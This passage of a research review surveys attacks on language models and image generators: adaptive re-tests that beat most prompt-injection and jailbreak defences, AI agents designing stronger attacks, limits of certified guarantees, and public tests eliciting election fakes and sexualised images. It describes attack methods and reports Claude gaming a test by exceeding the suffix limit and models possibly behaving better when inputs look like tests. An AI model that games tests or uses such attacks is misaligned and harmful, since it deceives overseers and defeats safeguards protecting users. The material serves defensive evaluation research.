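Over 500 attempts, the random changes made success between 3.5 and 22 times as likely as resending the original text did. But a successful variation worked only about 20% of the time when Hughes and colleagues sent it again. Best-of-N only has to find one unlikely answer, whereas a GCG suffix is meant to make compliance the most likely answer.

### Which tools carried over

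PGD carried over almost unchanged to language models that read images, and adversarial training has followed. Retraining a whole model on attacked images costs too much, so developers fine-tune only the image encoder and put it back. McDonald and colleagues compared three versions of LLaVA on captioning and question-answering tests under attack. The ordinary version averaged 1.0, one with a robust encoder averaged 20.1, and one trained adversarially throughout averaged 61.5. In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train the encoder to match an attacked image to both the original encoder's output for the clean image and a full caption. They report better results than earlier encoders at a budget of 2/255.

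A robust encoder also makes other safeguards more useful. McDonald and colleagues told models to ignore text in a picture, then used PGD to alter the picture so that the models would repeat the text. The instruction made the attack much harder on the most robust version of LLaVA but did not protect the ordinary version. Longer reasoning also helped little until the encoder was robust.

Gradients are less useful for attacking text models than image classifiers, because in text they can suggest a swap but not predict its effect. GCG compensates by trying hundreds of swaps at each step, so it is more like the query-based attacks on classifiers than like PGD. In tests of text models, there is therefore a greater risk of mistaking a weak attack's failure for robustness. The planted problems of Carlini and colleagues help reduce this risk because they can expose a weak attack beforehand.

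The perturbation budget hardly carried over, because a jailbreak doesn't have to resemble an original input. The nearest substitute is the number of attempts, which a tester can count and a service can limit. The attack success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 0.6% with one attempt, 41% with 100 and 78% with 10,000, so a rate given without the number of attempts is as incomplete as a robust accuracy given without its $\epsilon$.

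## Studies that re-tested defences of language models

Most designers of language model defences have tested them against fixed lists of old attack prompts, or against ready-made algorithms such as greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) that nobody had adapted to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) re-tested twelve of these defences with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although most of the designers had reported success rates near zero. An earlier study had used adaptive attacks to re-test thirteen defences, mostly of image classifiers.

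Some of the defences are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. Others are meant to stop prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email, to make the model act against its user's intent.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

| Family | How it works | Defences | Highest success rate in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
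| Prompting | Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% for all three |
| Training | Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96–100% |
| Filtering | A second model looks for attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% for PIGuard, about 90% or more for the rest |
| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that the attacker is assumed not to know | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every trial for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

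The researchers used four kinds of attack and chose the ones they expected to work best against each defence:

- **Gradients.** They ran GCG against RPO only, because gradient attacks on text are still unreliable. It succeeded 96% of the time.
- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacking model gets five tries per session and sees the target's output and a score after each. Training then adjusts its weights.
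- **Search.** One language model rewrites earlier attempts and another rates the results from 1 to 10. The program keeps a varied pool of the best attempts and sends the target up to 800 queries.
- **People.** More than 500 people entered an online competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

The automated scores were sometimes misleading, so the researchers checked the attacks by hand. Against StruQ, for example, the reinforcement-learning attacker raised its score by repeating a string many times, which showed nothing about the defence.

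Adversarial training had made image classifiers more robust by attacking the current network at every training step. The three training defences mostly used attacks prepared in advance instead, and the models did not learn to resist new attacks.

### From 1% to 99%

Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from the rest of the prompt, and tells the model to attend to the trusted part. The researchers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a simulated assistant handles messages, calendars and travel bookings while an attacker plants instructions in the material it reads. The table compares AgentDojo's fixed attack template with the adaptive search on four models. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist prompt injection.

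| Model | Fixed attack, no defence | Fixed attack, Spotlighting | Search, no defence | Search, Spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 1% | 96% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 0% | 75% | 47% |

With MetaSecAlign, Spotlighting appeared to stop 99% of fixed-template attacks, but the search succeeded 99% of the time, typically after 37 queries. Most of the apparent protection came from the model, which resisted the fixed template fairly well without Spotlighting. The fixed template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, so it could not be used to measure whether any added defence helped.

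GPT-5 Mini is also the exception to the study's main result. Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate against it from 75% to 47%, which may be a real benefit. The researchers believe a larger budget would raise the rate, but they did not test this.

Some of the filters reduced successful attacks, but the model also completed far fewer ordinary tasks. On AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of these tasks without a defence and 39% with either Protect AI or PIGuard.

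### People and programs

The researchers compared people with the search on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. For each combination, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, since hundreds of them could try each challenge and the search had one run. Three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

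The share of submissions that succeeded is harder to interpret, because the competition paid for the shortest working prompt, which gave people a reason to keep submitting variations of an attack that already worked. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard, but the filter is unlikely to have made the model less safe.

### Five ways the problem may have become harder

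Eight months before the re-test, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, had argued that research on language models was in a worse position than research on classifiers had been. They warned that another decade of work might produce no meaningful progress. Their main comparisons are these:

| | Image classifier | Language model |
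|---|---|---|
| Success | The label is wrong | Someone must judge whether a free-form answer is harmful |
| Bounds | A fixed budget, such as 8/255 per pixel value | Any text, and sometimes changes to the weights |
| Search | Gradients reliably find strong attacks | People often find stronger attacks than programs do |
| Guarantees | Proofs exist for small changes | Defences have no formal basis |
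| Reproducibility | Researchers keep a fixed copy of the model | Companies change hosted models without notice |

Researchers usually have a language model judge whether answers are harmful, and a defence may use a similar model as a filter. In the extreme case, the defence uses the judge itself to block harmful answers, and gets a perfect score even if the judge misses some of them.

Rando and colleagues also consider several objections. One is that researchers deliberately chose the harder problem, because they could have set an artificial limit on text attacks, such as a prefix of fixed length, but preferred to study realistic attackers. Another is that preventing jailbreaks should be simpler than classifying pictures, because a model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions,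 so even defining what the model must never reveal is difficult. They accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but think this progress is mostly in average behaviour and hardly at all in the worst case.

They recommend that researchers either demonstrate a concrete danger in a real system or study a small problem that they can define exactly. We can use later work to check each of their five comparisons separately.

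### Success is easier to define for agents

Success is much easier to define when an attacker wants an agent to do something specific. Rando and colleagues acknowledge this for prompt injection, though they note that a good test needs a realistic environment. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built such a test for web-browsing agents in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*. Each of their 360 pages contains a pop-up with an ordinary-looking request and a button that leads somewhere the attacker controls. The attack succeeds if the agent downloads a file, types into a fake sign-in page or grants a permission. A program checks for this in the agent's actions and the site's logs, so nobody has to judge whether an answer is harmful.

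The adaptive attacker knows how the defence works but not its weights. A language model uses the defence's responses to rewrite the pop-up and change the page's appearance for up to ten rounds. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on average, both for agents given only screenshots and for agents also given a list of the page's buttons and fields.

That average overstates how much adaptation contributed. The unmodified pages already succeeded against the defended agents 78% of the time for the first type and 81% for the second, and most of the defences made almost no difference. Adaptation had its clearest effect on SnapGuard, which analyses the screenshot. For agents with the list of page elements, the attack's success rate against SnapGuard rose from 15.9% to 80.6%. Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms had come from a check of image complexity, which the plain borders of the original pages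 had triggered.

Zhang and colleagues also retrained one detector on their own pages. It then blocked all the unmodified attacks, but its false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for one type of agent and to 76.7% for the other. They report no adaptive attack on the retrained detector. All of these attacks were optimised against agents running one small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, though the successful pages also worked unchanged on two other models.

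### AI agents improve the search

The comparison about search has become outdated faster, at least for attackers who have the model's weights. In *Claudini*, an AI agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, received code for 33 existing attack methods, their results and a fixed computing budget. In each of about 100 rounds, it designed a new method, ran it and read the results.

The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The agent developed its methods on one harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others. The best methods from two separate runs succeeded on 75% and 80% of these, compared with 47.5% for the best existing method. On the second target, MetaSecAlign 70B, the agent's best method succeeded every time, while the best existing method, even after automatic tuning, succeeded 82% of the time. The agent had developed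 its method on three unrelated models, with the sole task of making them produce random tokens.

The agents mostly recombined known ideas. When Claude started with GCG alone, its best loss on the random-token task was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it started with the full library. The agents also needed supervision. Late in one run, Claude began to game the test by lengthening the suffix beyond the limit and trying many random seeds, which improved its training score but not its results on new requests.

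These results weaken the claim that automated search on text is close to hopeless. But they depend on white-box access and an exact target phrase, which give the agent a number to minimise. The agents also started with working code, whereas many agents in AutoAdvExBench failed because they could not get old research code to run.

### Effort as a substitute for a budget

A tester can measure how much computation an attack takes instead of counting attempts. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) count the arithmetic operations an attacker uses to run the target, any attacking model and the judge. They plot the attack's success rate against the average number of operations, and report the point at which the attack has succeeded on half of the requests. Counting attempts would treat one step of GCG, which runs the target over 100 times, as equal to sending one prompt.

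The table gives their results for three sizes of Qwen2.5, with compute in trillions of operations. The template attack disguises a request with one of eight ready-made methods, chosen at random for each attempt.

| Parameters | GCG: compute to break half | GCG: success after 10 steps | Templates: compute to break half | Templates: success after 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20 | 99% | 8 | 99% |
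| 3 billion | 174 | 81% | 13 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 400 | 73% | 23 | 94% |

Breaking the largest model with GCG took 20 times as much compute as breaking the smallest, but most of that increase arises because the largest model is about 15 times as large, so each step of the attack takes far more compute. GCG's lower success rate on the largest model is better evidence that it is harder to break with this attack. Size gave almost no protection against the templates.

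Whether extra safety training appeared to help Qwen3-4B depended on the attack used to test it. PAIR's rewritten prompts broke the version with extra training less often (75% instead of 98%), but GCG broke it more often (67% instead of 36%).

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested no adaptive attacks and no model above 8 billion parameters. Their GCG runs had ten steps of 128 candidates, or 1,280 trial swaps per request, compared with 256,000 in the original method. Running these ten steps on 200 requests took only 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor, or one to three minutes per request.

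Some researchers argue that a defender can succeed by making attacks too expensive to be worthwhile. *The Attacker Moves Second* is stricter, and would not call a defence secure if a cluster of processors could break it in a day. Cost may well deter a spammer, but it would have to be far higher to deter an attacker who expects a large reward, and none of the measured costs comes close.

### What guarantees for text cover

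Defences that use randomness are particularly hard to re-test. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) built a stronger version of the GCG attack and optimised it against the whole defended system. In one test, optimising it against the model alone cut its success rate from 88% to 8%. Four defences without randomness had almost no robustness to the full attack, while three that randomly alter the prompt still appeared to stop 62–88% of attacks.

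Chen and colleagues doubt those higher figures because the attacker could add 20 tokens, which is enough to change what a request means. They suspect that the randomness merely obstructed the attacker's search, as it had for some classifier defences.

They therefore also proved lower limits, which don't depend on any attack, for a detector that scores prompts as harmful or harmless. Suppose the program hides each token with probability $\beta$ and averages the detector's scores over many such copies. If a harmful prompt scores $p$ and an attacker replaces $d$ of its tokens, the new average is at least

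$$p_{\text{adv}} \geq p - (1 - \beta^d)$$

The program hides all $d$ tokens that the attacker changed with probability $\beta^d$, and the detector then receives the same input as it would have from the original prompt. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the original score is a perfect 1, the limit is 0.1 for one changed token, 0.01 for two and 0.0001 for four.

These limits are so low that the guarantee requires a very low threshold for flagging prompts. Chen and colleagues flag a prompt if its average exceeds 0.000046, or roughly one flagged copy in 22,000. At that threshold, the guarantee for a detector based on GPT-4o covered an average of 2.00 changed tokens, or 2.02 when the program replaced tokens at random instead of hiding them. In a test of six detector settings, raising the threshold to 0.1 reduced the average guarantee to zero.

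A guarantee much larger than about two tokens would make little sense for these short prompts. Chen and colleagues judged that replacing about three well-chosen tokens would usually remove the harmful meaning, after which the detector ought to change its answer. The guarantee's narrow scope is a more serious limitation than its size. It covers the detector's answer when a few tokens are replaced, but not the language model's reply or a request put in new words. *CluCERT* (2025) similarly criticises earlier guarantees based on hiding words as ineffective against attacks that preserve the meaning.

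Other guarantees have problems of their own. SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, makes random changes to the characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on the results. Its guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once at least $k$ characters of its suffix have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on two models with 7 billion parameters and found that success falls gradually instead. For GCG on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

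$$\text{ASR}(k) \approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013$$

which never reaches zero. Their replacement guarantee allows a small failure rate, which the defender estimates from existing attacks. It is more realistic, but it no longer covers every possible attack, because someone could design a suffix to survive random changes.

In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) show the model many random selections of the user's tokens and take a vote among its answers. They assume that the attacker can't change the developer's instructions. They treat the result as guaranteed if the winning answer leads by more than $1 - 2P_0$ of the votes, where $P_0$ is the chance that a selection contains none of the tokens the attacker changed.

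This condition is too weak. Suppose each selection contains 10 of 20 tokens and the attacker changes one. Then $P_0$ is 0.5, and any majority meets the condition. But half of the selections contain the changed token, and an attacker who reversed those votes could turn a result of 60 to 40 into 10 to 90. A valid condition would require a lead of more than $2(1-P_0)$, which is impossible in this example. Cheng and colleagues also report that their method cut the success rate of gradient attacks on Llama 3 from 84.2% to 1.2%. This experimental result doesn't depend on the proof, but an adaptive attack could still overturn it.

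For agents, the design of the system can provide a more useful guarantee. In "plan-then-execute" defences such as CaMeL, the agent decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted text, so instructions hidden in that text can't add new actions. However, an agent can't work this way if it must read a message to find out what to do next. The twelve-defence study left these defences out because its attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen tasks.

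### What a re-test can establish

Results on hosted models are still hard to reproduce because the company can change the model between the original test and the re-test. Unlike a classifier, a language model may also behave better when its input looks like a test, which would make it seem safer than it is in use.

A re-test can still refute a claim. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported a 2% success rate for attacks on AgentDojo, and one search that succeeded 96% of the time was enough to show that this figure did not hold for adaptive attackers. Attacks on GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting succeeded 47% of the time, but this does not show that the system stops 53% of attacks. The result came from one search with at most 800 queries per task, and a better search could only raise the success rate. *Claudini* proposes that every new defence should at least survive attacks designed by AI agents.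 No claim of robustness would be credible for a defence that failed this test, but a defence could pass and still be vulnerable to attacks the agents had not found.

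## Observations of image generators in public use

Journalists, campaign groups and security companies test finished image generators, with the filters on, by asking for pictures as any customer can. Most of their prompts simply describe the picture they want. The testers can't see which model or filter handled a request.

### Fake election pictures

Many of these tests concern elections. Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) cite a poll in which 57% of Americans were very or extremely concerned that organisations would use AI to spread misleading information during the 2024 US election.

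In spring 2026 the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested six image generators. Lawrence Norden, a co-author of the study, describes the method in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. The team chose major AI products and familiar false claims, such as election workers stuffing ballot boxes. It then asked chatbots to write 100 prompts for pictures that would seem to prove the claims. Most of the chatbots refused, but Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, wrote all 100.

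Every generator made some convincing fakes from these prompts, including a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Norden said the team contacted the major AI companies in August, on the day it published the study, and that all those it had heard from were willing to talk.

The Brennan Center reran the prompts in October. According to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026), one company had improved significantly, two had made convincing fakes easier to create, and the rest had changed little. The table combines that article with details from Ahmed's *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (2026).

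| Product | Spring 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Occasional realistic fakes. The fast version removed a "fictional" label that the slower version had insisted on. | Cartoons instead of realistic pictures. The slower version refused the fake memo outright. |
| Gemini | Visible watermark | More realistic pictures with only an invisible watermark |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made the order, with some garbled text |

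The title of the Brennan Center's article on the repeat test, *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026), overstates these results, since most of the six products did not get worse. The change at Meta AI is also weak evidence because it concerns a single prompt. An unchanged generator that refuses a prompt half the time has a one-in-four chance of refusing it in April and complying in October. The improvement in ChatGPT is more convincing because the cartoons appeared consistently.

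Some refusals were partial. When the team asked the generator from Runway, a video company, for an image of someone tampering with mail ballots, it drew the scene with ordinary mail instead. The team then uploaded the image to Gemini and asked it to add the ballots, which it did. The team would have missed this workaround if it had tested each product separately.

A different test in the same month gave a much worse result for OpenAI. *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026), from NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, reports that the company's new generator produced false images about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. Both results could be right, because the Brennan Center asked about election fraud instead, and OpenAI may have strengthened its safeguards for only one of these subjects.

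Earlier tests also show how much the choice of prompts matters. In March 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, tried 40 prompts on each of four generators and got election disinformation 41% of the time. Midjourney did worst, at 65%. That year, NewsGuard also tried 20 prompts based on false news stories, and Midjourney produced fakes for nine (45%), Grok for 16 (80%) and OpenAI's DALL·E for two (10%).

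An image generator's developer may allow the images that a tester is trying to elicit. Columbia Journalism Review describes a 2025 test in which the Tow Center, a journalism research centre, asked six generators to show 15 public figures at a protest. Grok and Meta AI had the fewest restrictions, and Google had recently loosened Gemini's. These differences partly reflect company policy, so testers need to know what safeguards are meant to block before they can measure how well they work.

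None of these tests measures how many voters saw AI-made fakes. NewsGuard counted 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms across 12 platforms by 26 October, but its count doesn't show how many of them involved AI. Most of the chatbots the Brennan Center tested could not recognise AI-generated pictures, even ones they had made themselves. A California law that took effect in August 2026 requires companies to put identifying data in generated images, but it doesn't require one company's tools to be able to read another's data.

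### Mindgard's tests of ChatGPT and Grok

Researchers at Mindgard, a British company that sells red teaming, changed a word or two in a prompt that was already spreading online as a joke, and ChatGPT produced realistic pictures of murdered and bound women, severe injuries and nudity. The BBC reported this in June 2026, and Capital FM republished the article as *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*.

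Mindgard had told OpenAI in May and received only an automated reply. After the BBC contacted the company, OpenAI said it had added safeguards against this type of prompt. The researchers then made further small changes and still got disturbing pictures.

The BBC article quotes Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, calling the prompt "perfectly innocent-looking". That only partly matches the company's own account. *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse* says that the prompt named no subject but told the model that its restrictions were gone. The prompt was therefore a jailbreak, though one that took very little skill.

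Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) describes a way to make sexualised pictures of fictitious and real people. Mindgard reported the method to OpenAI in January and published it in February. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Mindgard showed the BBC a new picture made with an altered version of the method.

Mindgard also found that the viral prompt worked on Grok, whose pictures it described as more stylised and less degrading than ChatGPT's. It reported the problem in June and again got an automated reply. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) adds that SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, did not respond to a request for comment. Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the prompt, but Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually work. Both accounts could be true, since a prompt that works one time in ten will fail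 five times in a row 59% of the time.

Neither Mindgard nor the BBC says how many attempts the pictures took, so the finding shows that ChatGPT could fail in this way but not how often it did. The comparison with Grok is even weaker because it relies on the researchers' impressions of an unstated number of pictures. Mindgard thinks the difference comes from the models' training data, but filters or hidden instructions could also cause it. Mindgard has a commercial interest in alarming results, though the BBC saw some of the pictures and OpenAI did not dispute that its product had made them.

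### Grok's pictures of real people

The largest documented failure began in late December 2025, when X users started replying to photographs of women with short requests for Grok to undress the women or put them in bikinis. Users did not need a jailbreak, and Grok often posted the altered picture publicly under the original, without the woman's consent.

Grok's pictures were public, so outsiders could count them. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026) summarises work by AI Forensics, a non-profit group that collected 50,000 posts asking Grok for pictures and 20,000 of the resulting images. Malwarebytes reports that 53% of the images were "explicit", and that 81% of those showed women and 2% showed children. "Explicit" is too strong a word, because AI Forensics was counting people in minimal clothing, such as underwear or swimwear.

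The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised pictures in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million pictures Grok posted in that period, and counted the sexualised ones with the help of an AI classifier. The estimate for children is based on only about 100 pictures in the sample, so chance alone could make it about 20% too high or too low. Errors in judging age, or in deciding what counts as sexualised, could shift it further. Both estimates exclude pictures that people made in private.

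In mid-January, X said it had stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing. Reporters then tested Grok with photographs and got sexualised pictures from 45 of 55 prompts. In a second round, they got them from 29 of 43, even when they said the people shown had not consented. The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few prompts the drop could be chance.

AI Forensics referred some of the material to French regulators as possible child sexual abuse material. In January 2026 the UK regulator Ofcom and the European Commission also opened formal investigations into X. Both are examining whether X met its legal duties to assess and reduce risks, not how often Grok produced such pictures.

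The episode does not show that other companies' generators were safe. Most chatbots show generated images only to the person who requested them, so an outsider could not have made a similar count for ChatGPT or Gemini.

### Why evidence on child sexual abuse material is indirect

In many countries, making a sexual image of a child is a crime even if the image is synthetic and made to test a safeguard. Outside testers therefore can't legally measure how often a generator's safeguards fail by sending it many such requests. Garraghan told Axios that spending more time on the viral prompt would probably have produced pictures that "will trigger police at your door".

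Researchers have to use other evidence. They can sample pictures that a service has already published and refer suspected cases to the authorities, as AI Forensics did. Hotlines can count reports of AI-generated material, but these counts also rise when people become more willing to report it, and they often don't show which generator made a picture. A tester can also check whether a generator makes sexual pictures of adults. If it does, that is a warning sign, but it doesn't show whether separate safeguards for children would have worked.

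Companies have filters for this material, but outsiders can't easily test those either. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, describes two kinds, hash matching and classifiers. Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. A newly generated picture normally won't match any of them, so finding it requires a classifier that recognises new material. Measuring how much such a classifier misses requires legal access to real examples. OpenAI says it runs several sets of evaluations for the higher-risk categories involving minors.

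In November 2025 the UK government proposed an exception in an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. It would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether a model can generate abuse material. The testers could also check the model's safeguards against extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Approved organisations could then measure these risks directly before a model's release, but journalists and independent researchers would still have to rely on indirect evidence unless ministers authorised them too.

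### Measuring a filter in live use

Companies can see far more than outsiders, but they also struggle to measure what their filters miss. When OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.0, it had an automated grader judge each picture ten times and used the consensus. It then calculated the share of violating pictures caught by the image filter, by the prompt filter, and by the prompt filter alone. The last figure measures the protection that would be lost without the prompt filter.

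The filters' combined catch rate of 96% includes only violations that the grader recognised. A picture that both the grader and the filters misjudge does not count as a miss, and repeating the judgement ten times does not help if the grader makes the same mistake each time.

OpenAI also warns in the card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 that the results do not represent how often rule-breaking prompts arise in live traffic. Suppose that one picture in 10,000 would violate the rules and the filters again caught 96% of violations. Out of 10 million pictures, about 1,000 would be violations and 40 would get through. A random check of 100,000 pictures that the filters had passed would most likely find no violations, because the expected number is 0.4. A company that wants to estimate its misses has to look where they are likely to be, such as in user reports or pictures that scored just below the filter's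 threshold.

False alarms are a bigger problem in live use than in a test full of violations. If the filters also blocked 0.5% of harmless pictures, that would be about 50,000 harmless pictures blocked to catch 960 violations. A developer might reasonably loosen such filters, which would let more violations through.

### How this compares with laboratory attacks

Blocking one prompt does little against its variations. Mindgard got past OpenAI's fixes with small changes to the prompts, and adaptive attacks have beaten defences that designers had tested only on old prompts. According to the BBC article, the UK's AI Security Institute found jailbreaks for every AI system it tested in 2025.

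Attack papers and public use give different pictures of how hard it is to cause a failure. RISE, an automated search, needed thousands of requests to reach fairly low rates of confirmed nudity on commercial generators, while Grok's users needed one sentence. This is partly because companies differ in what they try to block. Attack papers also tend to leave out plain requests that already work, since those don't show that an attack is effective. Someone who read only those papers could conclude that misuse takes more skill than it does.

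Most attack papers study nudity and violence, which a detector can look for in the picture itself. An image of a woman in a bikini is usually harmless, but is abusive if someone generated it from her holiday snapshot without her consent. A fake government memo looks like a real one. An image detector can't judge these cases without information about who the woman is and whether she agreed, or whether the memo exists. Automated searches that use such detectors to evaluate images would therefore miss much of what went wrong with Grok and in the election tests.

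Companies change their image generators without announcing it, which makes outside tests as hard to repeat as automated ones. When Grok refused Axios's requests, the company might have changed a filter, or the refusals might have been chance. The Brennan Center reduced this problem by keeping its prompts and running them again several months later, which few outside testers do. It found that Gemini's visible watermark was gone, but it couldn't tell when or why Google had removed it.

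Outside testers and AI companies both publish selectively. A newspaper is unlikely to report that a chatbot refused 50 requests, and a security company has little reason to advertise an attack that failed. AI companies choose which tests to publish, including those they run before release. Outside tests are therefore most informative when the testers choose their prompts in advance and report every result, including refusals.
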